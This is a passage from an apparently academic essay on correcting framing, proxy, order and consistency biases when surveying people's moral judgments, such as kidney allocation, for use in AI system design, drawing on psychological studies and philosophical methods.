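It would be especially useful to know whether framing sways everyone occasionally or a minority almost always. Researchers could identify such a minority and question them further, but if everyone is occasionally swayed, researchers would have to vary the wording for the whole sample.

### Averaging over frames

The easiest correction is to randomise the wording and order, then average the answers. This stops a single loaded wording from biasing the whole dataset, but the average may not match anyone's view.

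In the disease problem, averaging 72% and 22% gives 47% support for the certain option. If everyone who switched did so in the expected direction, 22% of people would choose the certain option under either wording, 28% would choose the gamble under either, and 50% would switch when the wording changed. A designer who read the average as a nearly even split would be wrong about half the population. If the people who switch saw both versions and settled on one answer, support for the certain option could end up anywhere from 22% to 72%.

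Averaging gives the right answer only if the two wordings bias people's judgments by equal amounts in opposite directions, and researchers usually can't tell whether they do. Researchers also choose which wordings to average, and adding a third that mentioned both the 200 survivors and the 400 deaths could change the result.

The wordings also have to mean the same thing. Some respondents may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400", so it could be rational for them to answer differently. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this explains their results, since experts presumably know that the numbers are exact. The problem is clearer with moral vocabulary. In *Wording effects in moral judgments*, O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010) had people judge the same stories using "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy".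 An act can be wrong without being blameworthy, so averaging those judgments would combine answers to different questions.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest predicting what people would say if they had seen both versions. This is a better target than an average, but the prediction may depend on the order in which people see the versions. Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave each participant two disaster problems, one worded in terms of deaths and the other in terms of lives saved. Participants' answers to the second problem shifted towards the answer favoured by the wording they had seen first, so people who have seen both wordings can still disagree because they saw them in different orders.

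Showing cases side by side doesn't guarantee a neutral answer either. Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024), in *Moral preference reversals*, ran six studies with 719 participants. When people judged the actions separately, they rated directly killing one person to save many as worse than indirectly killing one person to save a few. When they judged the two together, the ranking reversed. The side-by-side ranking may be better because people can see how many more lives are at stake, or worse because the numbers distract them from how the victim dies. Landy and colleagues think their results support the view that people sometimes construct moral judgments on the spot. If so, there may be no earlier view to recover.

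Showing respondents both wordings of a case together is a good default, since they can at least see that the facts are the same. Researchers should randomise which wording comes first and record which respondents still waver between answers.

### Hiding race but keeping the postcode

To remove a substantive bias, researchers can hide the feature that causes it, or estimate the feature's effect and subtract it. Hiding the feature often fails because other features act as proxies for it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg give the example of a postcode, which can reveal something about race and wealth.

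Suppose a kidney survey gives each patient's race and postcode. Half the city's patients live in the south, where 80% of patients are Black, and half in the north, where 20% are. Respondents ignore the postcode and, in effect, take 0.5 points off a Black patient's score. The researchers then delete race from the data and fit a model to the rest. The model will take about 0.3 points off the score of every patient from the south (0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2)), because respondents gave patients there lower scores on average. Black patients' average disadvantage falls from 0.5 to 0.18 points, but white patients in the south now lose points too.

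It would have been better to leave race in while fitting the model, then set its weight to zero before making predictions. The model would then assign the half point to race and nothing to the postcode. Since the patients in a survey are fictional, researchers could also assign race and postcode independently, so that the postcode couldn't stand in for race in the fitted model.

Researchers could hide race from respondents, but respondents may guess it from the postcode. Assigning postcodes independently of race wouldn't prevent this, because it doesn't change what people associate with a neighbourhood. If researchers show race, people who suspect that the survey is testing them for racism may answer more fairly than they would decide in private.

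Subtracting the effect of race is also harder when race changes how much respondents weigh another feature. Suppose they lower a white patient's score by 0.2 points for heavy drinking and a Black patient's by 0.6. A fair model should use the same penalty for both, but the data don't show whether it should be 0.2, 0.6 or something in between.

Researchers need the data they wanted to hide in order to check whether any of this has worked. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg acknowledge this in a footnote. They propose comparing a Black patient's chance of getting a kidney with a white patient's, "other features being equal". But in the example above, the model that never saw race gives Black and white patients with the same postcode the same score, so researchers who hold postcode equal will find no bias. They will find it only if they have already decided that postcode isn't a good reason for treating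 patients differently.

Deciding whether to hold a feature equal is easy for postcodes but hard for waiting time. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg note that some patients have been on the list longer because better doctors diagnosed them earlier. Researchers will miss this advantage if they hold waiting time equal, but they may treat a reasonable rule as bias if they don't. A hospital could give the race data to an independent auditor and keep it out of the software that advises surgeons, but the auditor would still have to decide what to hold equal.

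### Choosing without knowing who you will be

A third approach is to ask people to choose as if they didn't know which of the affected people they would be. It comes from Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose principles for their society without knowing their own place in it.

Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, tested this in seven experiments with over 6,000 participants. Some participants reasoned about a dilemma from behind the veil before judging the ordinary version. They more often favoured the utilitarian option, the one with the greatest total benefit. The effect appeared in a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical dilemma, a choice of policy for driverless cars, and a real decision about which of two charities should get a donation. They report that anchoring, reasoning about probabilities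 and taking another person's perspective don't explain the effect.

The result makes sense if people imagine that they are equally likely to be anyone involved. When one death would save five people, someone equally likely to be any of the six has a five-in-six chance of surviving if the one dies, and a one-in-six chance otherwise.

Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, applied the method to rationing ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants in two online samples (414 and 1,276 people) considered which policy they would want if they didn't know whether they were younger or older. This shifted opinion towards saving younger patients. Older participants had opposed favouring the young, but came to support it.

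The reversal suggests that self-interest had influenced the older participants. But the veil hides only the respondent's age, and in this study it made the patients' ages matter more. Suppose a ventilator would give a younger patient 50 more years of life and an older patient 10. Someone with an even chance of being either patient can expect 25 more years if the policy is to save the younger one and 5 if it is to save the older one. An older person might have opposed favouring the young because they believe in "first come, first served" rather than out of self-interest. The veil question could have changed their answer too, by directing their attention to expected years of life.

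A designer who corrects every judgment with the equal-chances version of the veil of ignorance takes a side in a dispute between moral theories. Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good* that their findings support consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their outcomes. Rawls used the veil to argue against utilitarianism, and denied that people behind it should assume they are equally likely to be anyone.

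The veil also leaves some questions open. Suppose 100 patients need a kidney, 50 kidneys are available, and ten of the patients have committed serious crimes. Excluding those ten raises everyone else's chance from 50% to about 56%. But someone equally likely to be any of the 100 has a 50% chance either way. If they care only about their own chance of getting a kidney, they have no reason to favour or oppose the exclusion. They then have to rely on their views about crime, which may include the prejudice the researchers hoped to remove.

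### Which features are irrelevant?

Almost everyone would agree that the order of two questions shouldn't affect who lives. So researchers who remove an order effect can usually expect respondents to accept the correction, even if nobody knows exactly what the corrected answer should be.

It is sometimes unclear whether an effect of order or wording is a bias. Judging the hiker first might give someone a reason to think again about the switch. Changing "Jim" to "you" in a dilemma may also change more than the wording. Demaree-Cotton argues that people know things about their own character and abilities that they don't know about Jim's. In one experiment she cites, 53% of non-philosophers said that Jim was obliged to shoot one person to save others, but only 19% said that "you" were. Averaging these answers would be a mistake if the difference reflects relevant information.

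People commonly disagree about whether age, past crimes and responsibility for illness should count. Most people in the kidney surveys thought age should, but they were divided on past crimes. An experiment can show that a patient's heavy drinking influenced the answer, but not whether it should have. The preferences about sex, status and age in driverless-car dilemmas raise the same problem.

### Features people reject but use

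One proposal is to exclude a feature from the model of a person's judgments only if that person rejects it when asked in general terms but still uses it when choosing. Suppose Maria says that wealth shouldn't affect who gets a kidney, but her choices favour richer patients. Researchers would remove the effect of wealth from her model. If Paul says that past crimes should count, and his choices reflect that, researchers would keep the effect of past crimes in his model.

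This is fairer than applying the majority's list of irrelevant features to everyone, because it holds each person to their own standards. Researchers don't need to prove that Maria uses wealth, since setting the weight to zero changes nothing if it was already zero. They need her choices mainly to discover the conflict and ask her about it.

They should ask, because her general answer isn't always the better one. The interviewee came to see working hours as a sign of quality of life, so deleting working hours would have removed something that person had just learned. General answers can also depend on which cases people have seen. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, 32% of philosophers who had rated the trapdoor case said that harming someone face to face is morally better than harming them less personally, compared with 22% of those who had rated the pushing case. Researchers should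 therefore ask some people the general question before the cases and others afterwards.

A judgment may also seem to conflict with a person's stated view because one feature is a proxy for another. Someone who says that age shouldn't matter may favour a 30-year-old patient because that patient is likely to live longer. Researchers can check this by varying age and life expectancy separately, as Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest. If the preference for younger patients disappears when life expectancy is equal, it didn't conflict with the stated view and doesn't need correcting on that ground.

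The proposal works worst on open prejudice. Researchers remove Maria's preference for rich patients if she is ashamed of it, but they give full weight to another respondent's preference for white patients if that respondent says race should count. Designers have good moral reasons to exclude that preference anyway, but they can't call this a correction by the respondent's own standards.

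## Asking people to reconcile conflicting verdicts

Researchers can also look for conflicts between a respondent's verdicts on different cases and ask the respondent to resolve them. They can do this without first listing biases or choosing a moral theory, because the method relies only on the respondent's own verdicts and the standard that people should treat like cases alike. Almost everyone accepts that standard.

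### Setting one case against another

The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar call this process moral consistency reasoning. They illustrate it with a true story from the Second World War, which Paulo (2019) repeats in *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered*. Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter on the run from the Nazis, collapsed at a family's door, snow-blind and close to death. The mother admired him, but the Nazis would have murdered her family for hiding him, and she thought it would be madness not to give him up. Her son Marius then asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were the one at their door. She was repelled by the idea of anyone surrendering Marius. She could find no morally relevant difference between the two cases, and the family decided to save Jan.

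Paulo sets out the model in five steps, using an argument by the philosopher Peter Singer. Most people think they must rescue a child drowning in a nearby pond, even if doing so ruins a new suit. Many of them also think it is acceptable to spend money on luxuries when that money could feed a starving child abroad.

1. The person reacts quickly to each case, and feels a duty to the drowning child but not to the starving one.
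2. They notice that the cases are similar and the reactions differ, and look for an explanation, such as distance.
3. They consult their intuitions about whether distance matters. If it doesn't, the inconsistency bothers them and they want to get rid of it.
4. They either revise the less tenable verdict or propose another difference, for example that many people could feed the starving child but only one person is near the pond.
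5. If they propose a difference, they test it on a new case without that difference. Singer imagines other people standing around the pond and doing nothing. If there is still a duty to rescue the child, the number of possible helpers doesn't explain the original verdicts, and the process starts again.

Giving up Jan and protecting Marius isn't a logical contradiction, because the verdicts are about different people. Campbell and Kumar call such verdicts practically inconsistent, meaning that they would require incompatible actions if the two cases were the same. The verdicts contradict each other only if we add that the cases are alike in every way that matters, and people can always dispute that.

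Reflective equilibrium adjusts judgments and principles to each other, but Marius compared one case with another without stating a principle. This makes consistency reasoning easier to use in a survey, since respondents don't have to formulate a principle or understand someone else's. But it also gives them less guidance. As Paulo points out, it can show people that they must give up a verdict, but it doesn't generate new verdicts on cases that have no counterpart.

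### Verdicts of 5 and 2

Suppose a survey asks how acceptable it would be to move certain patients down the waiting list for a kidney, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 6 (completely acceptable). Nadia gives a 5 for a man who damaged his kidneys by smoking, and a 2 for a woman who damaged hers in a motorcycle race. Both patients knew the risks. When asked, Nadia agrees that the cases are alike in every way that matters. She could reconcile her verdicts in several ways:

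| New verdicts (smoker, racer) | Remaining gap | Total change | What Nadia now thinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 0 | 3 points | Both patients should lose priority |
| 4, 4 | 0 | 3 points | Both should, but only just |
| 3, 3 | 0 | 3 points | Neither should, but only just |
| 2, 2 | 0 | 3 points | Neither should lose priority |

All four options in the table are consistent, although the first and last imply opposite hospital policies. Preferring the smallest total change doesn't help to choose between them, because each requires a total change of three points. Averaging doesn't help either, because the average is 3.5, which isn't on the scale, and the nearest answers are on opposite sides of the line between acceptable and unacceptable.

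Campbell and Kumar would have Nadia revise the less tenable verdict. Researchers could try to identify it by asking how sure she is of each. Suppose she is three times as sure about the smoker, so the researchers count each point of change to that verdict three times and reconcile the two verdicts with the smallest weighted total. Both verdicts then become 5. But if they square the changes before weighting them, so that large revisions count disproportionately more, both become 4. The researchers can't tell from Nadia's answers which formula to use. She may also be surer about the smoker because she dislikes smokers.

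Adding more cases can break the tie, but whoever picks the cases can steer the result. If the researchers add a skier who broke a rib and lost a kidney, and Nadia gives a 2, the smallest total change that makes her verdicts agree is to set all three to 2. If they add a heavy drinker instead, and she gives a 5, the smallest change is to set all three to 5. The result would be harder to steer if the researchers used many cases and drew them by a rule set in advance.

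Reflective equilibrium has the same gap. In a dissertation on how philosophers choose between moral theories, Fanselow objects that when an intuition conflicts with a principle, the method requires us to revise one of them without specifying which.

### From a verdict to a rule

Paulo tries to fill part of this gap by borrowing from the common law, where judges decide cases partly by following earlier ones. In his version, people describe the case, state the moral question it raises, reason about that question, and answer it with a tentative rule. The rule determines the verdict and then applies to later cases.

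If the rule gives an unacceptable answer in a later case, people can narrow it, which lawyers call distinguishing. Paulo follows the legal philosopher Joseph Raz in requiring that the new rule be the old one with a further condition added, and that it still justify the verdict in the original case.

Nadia's verdict on the smoker suggests the rule that patients who knowingly risked their kidneys should lose priority. She could protect the racer by adding "unless they were trying to achieve something difficult". The narrower rule satisfies both of Raz's conditions and lets her keep her 5 and her 2. The exception may reflect a sincere view about what makes a risk worth taking, or it may be an excuse for liking racers more than smokers.

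A stated rule is useful because researchers can test it. They could ask Nadia about someone who hurt their kidneys in a motorcycle race entered only to win a bet. If she still gives a 2, the exception for achievement doesn't explain her verdict.

But Paulo's method doesn't determine which rule to start from. He notes that Jan's case could fall under "help those who are in danger" or "protect your family", and the two rules support opposite verdicts. He also accepts that Raz's conditions only narrow the options. So the method is good for recording and testing a resolution, but people still have to choose one.

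Some hard choices involve no inconsistency. In occupied Paris, a student asked the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre whether he should look after his mother or join the Free French forces. Both seemed right, but he couldn't do both. Paulo argues that consistency reasoning doesn't apply here, since the student had no verdict to take back. Many choices about who gets a kidney are similar. A respondent torn between a parent of two and a patient who has waited seven years isn't being inconsistent, so asking them to be consistent won't help.

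### What people do when asked again

*Fallible but improvable*, a 2026 study, tested whether people reconcile their verdicts when given the chance. After two exploratory studies with 148 and 451 participants, the main experiment had 1,313 people judge five pairs of cases on a 6-point scale. The researchers had written the two cases in each pair to be morally equivalent. Everyone then judged the cases again. One group saw them on separate screens, as before. A second group saw both cases of a pair on one screen. A third group also saw them together, but first looked at their earlier answers and said whether these were consistent.

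In the first round, people gave different ratings to the two cases in 62% of pairs. In the second round, those pairs changed as follows:

| How people saw the cases again | Gap shrank (including closed) | Gap closed completely | Gap stayed the same | Gap grew | Average fall in inconsistency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 56% | 38% | 37% | 7% | 23% |
| Together | 68% | 52% | 25% | 7% | 38% |
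| Together, after the consistency question | 66% | 51% | 29% | 5% | 48% |
| All participants | 63% | 46% | 30% | 7% | 36% |

A person's inconsistency score is the sum of the gaps in all five pairs, so it ranges from 0 to 25. The average started at about 5 in every group, or one point per pair.

Some of this improvement could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusual results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The four middle columns cover only pairs that were inconsistent at first, and some of those would match the second time by chance. In the group that saw the cases separately, 39% of pairs matched in the first round. If these people had answered afresh with the same chance of matching, about 39% of their inconsistent pairs would have matched in the second round. The actual figure was 38%, which by itself is no evidence that people reconciled their verdicts.

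However, this group's average inconsistency score fell 28%, from 5.11 to 3.68. Regression to the mean can't explain the fall, because the score includes the pairs that matched at first. If people had answered afresh, many of those pairs would no longer have matched, and total inconsistency would have stayed about the same.

The 23% in the table is lower because it averages each person's percentage change. Someone who goes from 6 to 4 improves by 33%, while someone who goes from 4 to 6 gets worse by 50%. Random swings like these would push the average slightly below zero, not up to 23%. The calculation has to leave out anyone who started at zero, but they can't have been more than about 2% of the people in the first two groups. Regression to the mean therefore probably explains little or none of the 23%.

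A narrower gap between paired ratings could still have causes other than reconciliation. People may have read more carefully the second time, or drifted towards the middle of the scale, which brings all ratings closer together. The researchers could check for drift by measuring the gaps between cases from different pairs. If those gaps shrank as much as the gaps within pairs, people weren't responding to the equivalence of the cases.

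The comparison between people who saw the cases separately and people who saw them together is more convincing. Chance, practice and drift should affect both groups, but scores fell by 15 percentage points more in the group that saw them together. The effect is small by the usual standards (0.27 standard deviations) but statistically clear. The consistency question added another ten points to the drop, which was not statistically significant, and it didn't increase the share of gaps that people closed.

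People who admitted their answers were inconsistent were more likely to reduce the inconsistency. But some admitted it and left it in place, and others removed it without acknowledging it. When someone knowingly keeps two conflicting verdicts, a designer should record both and treat the person as undecided, since any forced reconciliation would be the designer's choice.

### Noticing other people's contradictions

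People may leave contradictions in place partly because they don't see them. *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?* (Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with samples representative of the UK population (814 and 1,623 people). Participants were better at recognising inconsistency in other people's judgments than in their own, for both moral and non-moral judgments.

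The second experiment tested three explanations for why people notice contradictions in others' judgments more than in their own, but the cause remains unclear. If people overlook their own contradictions because they want to look good to themselves, having to account for their judgments should help them notice, but it made no difference. People spent longer reviewing others' answers than their own, but this explained only a small part of the gap. The results also didn't support the idea that people see contradictions in others because they don't understand the others' reasoning.

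A survey could use this result by showing a respondent's pair of verdicts anonymously to a second respondent, who would say whether the verdicts fit together. The first respondent would then see the comment and decide whether to change anything. This seems more promising than telling people to be more self-critical. But the second respondent might see a contradiction where the first had an unstated reason, so the first should be able to give that reason and keep both verdicts.

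### When a case changes a principle

Conflicts between a case and a principle can also lead people to revise their views. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, asked people how much they agreed that, in life-or-death situations, you should do whatever it takes to save the most lives. People usually agree strongly. Participants first judged six short stories. For one group, the last was the transplant dilemma, in which a doctor could kill one patient and use the organs to save five. Almost everyone rejects killing the patient. The other group didn't see that story.

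In the first experiment, people who had read the transplant dilemma agreed with the principle 0.79 standard deviations less than people who hadn't. Six hours later the difference was still 0.59 standard deviations, though only 67 of the original 195 participants came back. The second experiment, in which 117 people completed both parts, added groups who first rated the principle after six hours, so they had no earlier rating to repeat. In these groups, a randomly chosen person who hadn't read the dilemma had a 67% chance of agreeing with the principle more strongly than one who had (50% would mean no effect).

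The participants could have restored consistency by approving of the killing, but they seem to have lowered their confidence in the principle instead. Perhaps they had never accepted it without exceptions. Lerner and Leslie (2013) draw on research showing that people often endorse false generalisations such as "All ducks lay eggs", and argue against favouring principles over verdicts on cases by default. Horne and colleagues allow that some participants may not have been thinking of killing innocent people when they read "whatever means necessary". For those people, the dilemma clarified the principle more than it changed their minds. Either way, a designer should prefer the later rating, because an AI system that followed the principle literally would apply it to the exceptions too.

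People can also become consistent through less welcome changes in their beliefs. *Deontological Coherence*, a 2016 paper by the psychologists Keith Holyoak and Derek Powell, describes moral judgment as fitting many beliefs together at once. Principles and facts influence the verdict, but as people move towards a verdict they also come to see the principles and facts differently, which is called a coherence shift. In earlier experiments on legal disputes, people came to rate the arguments as more favourable to the side they were about to support.

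In a survey about who should receive a kidney, someone leaning towards patient A might come to think that A's dependants matter more and that B's long wait matters less. Their final views would fit together well, but partly because they already favoured A. Researchers can look for this by asking people, before and after they choose, how much each feature matters. If a feature's rating rises only among people who chose the patient it favours, the choice probably produced the added consistency, which is weak evidence for the verdict.

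### The pull of the first answer

When people reconcile their verdicts on two cases, the result can depend on which case they judged first. Minding Our Way's *You're allowed to be inconsistent* describes a woman, Carol, who says that a homeless person who steals $10,000 from a middle-class family should get five years in prison. When she is then asked about a rich banker who steals $10 million, she first thinks of about ten years, but that seems too lenient next to her earlier answer, so she says life. If she does this only to be consistent, without asking what was behind either reaction, it may be what the essay calls false consistency. If she had judged the banker first, she might have said ten years and then felt pressure to give the homeless person a light sentence.

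Kumar and May, in *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, think that some of the order effects an earlier section treated as bias are the result of reasoning. On their account, people who condemn pushing someone in front of a runaway trolley and then condemn flipping the switch see no relevant difference between the cases, so they apply their firmer verdict to both. If they are right, averaging the answers over both orders would undo some of the results of that reasoning.

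Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, reply that there are other explanations. For example, the pushing case may draw attention to one causal structure, which people then apply to the switch case. A fair test would let participants revise both answers at the end. If people are reasoning about the pair, those who saw the switch first should end up with much the same verdicts as those who saw it second. If the groups still differ, order is partly influencing their verdicts.

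Respondents may also reconcile their verdicts because they think the researchers want them to. Horne and colleagues made their aim hard to guess by including unrelated stories and statements, and the six-hour delay makes it less likely that people were just trying to look consistent. The aim is harder to hide when two similar cases appear on one screen, or when a survey asks people whether they have contradicted themselves.

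Researchers could measure the pressure to reconcile verdicts by telling one group that most people change their answers to agree and another that most people leave them different. If the answers follow the hint, the reconciled verdicts are weak evidence. Researchers could also include pairs of cases that look alike but differ in a way the respondent has already called important. Someone who gives even those cases the same rating is probably responding to how they are presented.

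### Who decides that two cases are alike?

Campbell and Kumar's model applies to cases that are alike "by one's own lights", but in *Fallible but improvable* the researchers decided which cases were equivalent. The 62% of pairs with different ratings may therefore come from people who contradicted themselves, people who accidentally rated the cases a point apart, and people who saw a difference the researchers thought irrelevant. Some of the 30% whose gap stayed the same may have had a good reason to leave it.

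Designers should therefore count a conflict only if the respondent agrees that the cases are alike. As with facts, it is better to ask in advance. Before rating the smoker or the racer, for example, Nadia could say whether any difference between them should affect their priority. If she says no but later proposes such a difference, researchers can test it on a new case, as in Campbell and Kumar's fifth step.

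This respects Nadia's standards, but it doesn't correct any prejudice in them. Paulo observes that Marius's question worked partly because the family saw Jan as a fellow Norwegian. If they had seen him as an outsider, they might have thought that justified treating him differently. Someone could then have asked whether it is right to treat outsiders differently, but the answer would depend on another judgment about which differences matter. Open prejudice therefore survives this correction too, unless it conflicts with something else the respondent believes.

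### Does consistency make verdicts better?

If two cases really are alike, at most one of Nadia's conflicting verdicts is right. After she reconciles them, either both are right or both are wrong. Reconciliation therefore improves the evidence about what is right only if people keep the better verdict more than half the time. If they kept it only half the time, they would become more consistent but no more accurate on average.

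Kumar and May offer examples in which people seem to have reconciled conflicting verdicts. Many people think it is wrong to support cruelty to dogs, see no relevant difference between dogs and pigs, and so stop eating meat from factory farms. They could also have restored consistency by caring less about dogs. Kumar and May also think consistency reasoning helped the gay rights movement. Straight people learned that a friend or relative they admired was gay, saw nothing wrong with that person, and extended the verdict to gay strangers.

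Rehren and Blunden argue that nobody has shown that such reasoning causes moral progress. The experiments that Campbell and Kumar cite concern trolley dilemmas, which may be weak evidence about prejudice, and the effects are small. In one, seeing the pushing case first changed ratings of the switch case by half a point on a seven-point scale. Small changes could add up over a lifetime, but only if people reason this way often and the changes last. Rehren and Blunden know of no research showing either. Horne and colleagues did find an effect that lasted six hours, but that is far too short to settle the matter, and the effect concerned a principle rather than a verdict on a case.

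The historical examples are also hard to interpret. Even if a society became both better informed and more tolerant, the people who learned the facts may not have been the ones who changed their moral views. Causation could also run the other way, since people who have become more tolerant may seek out gay friends, and gay people may be more willing to come out to them. Or a third factor, such as education or pressure to conform, could have caused both changes.

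Rehren and Blunden's argument concerns whole societies. A designer doesn't need to explain the gay rights movement, but does need some reason to think that people keep the better of two conflicting verdicts. Researchers could test this with pairs in which one verdict rests on a factual mistake, asking respondents to reconcile each pair before and after correcting the mistake. If most respondents dropped the same verdict before the correction as after it, that would be evidence that people tend to keep the better verdict when they reconcile a pair. If respondents had at first kept the verdict they later dropped about half the time or more, researchers should supply the facts before asking for consistency.

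## Whether slow judgments are better evidence than quick ones

Several of the corrections described so far give people more facts, more time or another case to compare, and then treat the later verdict as better than the first. This assumes that reflection changes people's verdicts and that the changes are improvements. Some psychologists also claim that reflection pushes verdicts towards saving the most lives. One of these claims can be true while another is false. For example, reflection could change many verdicts in no particular direction, or it could push everyone the same way and make their judgments worse.

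### Quick and slow processes

According to dual-process accounts, people make moral judgments through at least two processes, which can lead to different verdicts on the same case. *A Dual Process Theory of Ethical Judgement* sets out a minimal version, in which one process is faster because it demands less attention and working memory. The psychologist Joshua Greene goes further, arguing that quick emotional reactions mostly produce deontological verdicts, which rest on rights and duties, while slower reasoning mostly produces utilitarian ones.

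Greene wanted to explain why most people in the runaway-trolley cases would flip the switch but wouldn't push someone to their death. He thinks the idea of pushing sets off a strong reaction that reasoning rarely overrides, and the idea of flipping a switch doesn't. If he is right, people should be more willing to push when they have time to think and less willing when they are rushed or distracted.

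### Prompting and preventing reflection

In *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment* (2012), Paxton, Ungar and Greene tried to make some participants more reflective by giving them the Cognitive Reflection Test before they judged moral dilemmas. The test's questions have tempting wrong answers. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants who took the test first gave more utilitarian verdicts.

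A register of replications, FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, lists two later attempts by other researchers to repeat this result and counts both as failures. One of them had 298 participants, compared with 92 in the original. *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)* describes a 2019 attempt in which people who took the test first gave the sacrifice an average acceptability rating of 3.54, and people who took it afterwards gave 3.66. That small difference is in the opposite direction from the original result and could easily be chance.

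Rushing people has had mixed results too. *A Dual Process Theory of Ethical Judgement* cites an experiment in which time pressure made people less utilitarian when killing one person would save only a few, but not when it would save the most people. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* tested time pressure on 1,100 people and distraction on another 311, and found that neither affected moral judgments.

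Pooling 68 experiments of these kinds, with about 14,000 participants, gives an average effect of 0.06 standard deviations in the direction Greene predicted. This is roughly the difference between 51% and 49% of people accepting the sacrifice, and it isn't statistically significant. Small experiments with contrary results also seem to be missing from the literature, and correcting for this brings the estimate to about zero. Perhaps some of the methods don't change how much people reflect, or rushed people misread the question. In experiments where a check showed that the method had worked, the average effect was 0.11, so a small real effect remains possible. But extra time probably won't change a survey's overall results much.

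### Reflective people

The link between utilitarian verdicts and a reflective thinking style has held up better. People who do well on the Cognitive Reflection Test tend to accept sacrificing one person to save several. Intelligence doesn't seem to explain this, since Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues (2019) found essentially no correlation (−0.02) between intelligence and such verdicts among 675 people.

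Gouiran and Cova (2024), in *Intellectually Rigorous but Morally Tolerant*, point out that most of these studies asked only whether the sacrifice was permissible, whereas utilitarianism implies that it is required. In two earlier studies that distinguished between these answers, more reflective people were more likely to call the sacrifice permissible but optional (correlations of 0.17 and 0.29), and no more likely to call it both permissible and required (−0.03 and −0.13).

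Gouiran and Cova suspected that reflective people are simply more lenient. To measure leniency, they wrote stories about minor, clear-cut wrongdoing with nothing to weigh against it. In two studies with 455 and 428 participants, more reflective people judged the wrongdoers less harshly, and this difference statistically explained part of their verdicts on moral dilemmas.

This matters when a designer chooses survey questions. If the designer asks whether it is acceptable to give a kidney to the patient who would gain the most years, reflective respondents may say yes because they find several choices acceptable. A system trained to treat "acceptable" as "best" would then infer that they support a policy of maximising years of life, which they may not.

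### First and second answers

Comparing people who reflect with people who don't shows only the net effect of reflection, as with supplying facts. To see which individuals change their verdicts, researchers have to ask each person twice, before and after reflecting.

In *The intuitive greater good*, Bago and De Neys (2018) gave participants dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save more. Participants first answered against a deadline while remembering a pattern of dots, which left little room for deliberation. They then saw the same dilemma again and answered with no time limit. Most final verdicts matched the first, and most people who ended up favouring the sacrifice had favoured it from the start. So utilitarian verdicts don't usually come from people overruling a deontological reaction.

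Greene's *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023) concedes that De Neys makes a compelling case that these dilemmas don't set a fast process against a slow one. But it still argues, mainly from studies of people with brain damage, that distinct emotional and rational processes are involved.

When someone gives the same answer quickly and again after time to think, the match is weaker evidence than it looks that the judgment holds up under scrutiny. People may stick to their first answer because they have just committed to it. Researchers can test for this by asking another group only for the unhurried answer. People may also not have reconsidered at all. *Can cognitive psychological research on reasoning enhance the discussion around moral judgments?* suggests that people usually deliberate when their first answer doesn't feel right, whatever that answer is. Someone who felt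 sure at once may have used the extra time only to confirm their answer.

### What people think about

In experiments from 2023, participants read one of the trolley cases, then saw eight arguments and ticked those they were considering. Some saw only arguments against the usual verdict on that case, some saw only arguments for it, and some saw four of each. Everyone then rated, on a seven-point scale, how permissible the sacrifice was.

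In the switch case, people who had seen any arguments against the usual verdict rated the sacrifice less permissible, both in the first experiment (802 people) and in a repeat (803). Views about pushing shifted only in the repeat, and only among people who had seen just the opposing arguments. Arguments for the usual verdict had no effect in either case, perhaps because people had already thought of them.

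A third experiment, with 1,001 people, added a two-minute wait. Waiting by itself changed nothing, but in the switch case, people who read the opposing arguments and then waited gave an average rating of 3.9, compared with 4.4 for those who read them and answered immediately. This difference was only just significant. Paxton, Ungar and Greene had reported a similar pattern in their second experiment, on consensual incest between adult siblings. A strong argument in the siblings' defence persuaded people more than a weak one did, but only when they had extra time to think.

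A survey designer who wants reflective answers should therefore give participants arguments to consider, not just more time. But whoever supplies the arguments can steer the answers, as with factual briefings. Showing both sides helps, although participants who saw four arguments for each side still ticked more for the usual verdict (about 2.1 on average) than against it (1.6).

Asking people for their own reasons avoids giving them arguments, but it can still favour some kinds of consideration. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes three experiments by Ng, Luke and Gawronski, with 165, 249 and 503 participants. Some participants had to think about reasons for their answers, and others had to rely on their intuitions. Everyone judged 48 dilemmas, which varied in whether a moral norm favoured acting and in how the benefits compared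 with the harms.

The researchers analysed the answers with a model that has three parameters. C is the chance that the consequences decide someone's answer. N is the chance that a norm decides it if the consequences don't, and I is the chance that the person opposes acting if neither does. When a norm forbids an act that would do more good than harm, the model gives:

**probability of approving the act = C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)**

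If C and N are both 0.3 and I is 0.5, the chance of approval is 54.5%. If thinking about reasons raises N to 0.5 and changes nothing else, that chance falls to 47.5%.

Thinking about reasons increased sensitivity to norms in all three experiments, but increased sensitivity to consequences in only one. The time people spent didn't explain the increase in sensitivity to norms, and people in the third experiment who reflected on their intuitions rather than their reasons didn't show it. This is some evidence against the view that quick emotion makes people sensitive to norms and slow thought makes them sensitive to consequences.

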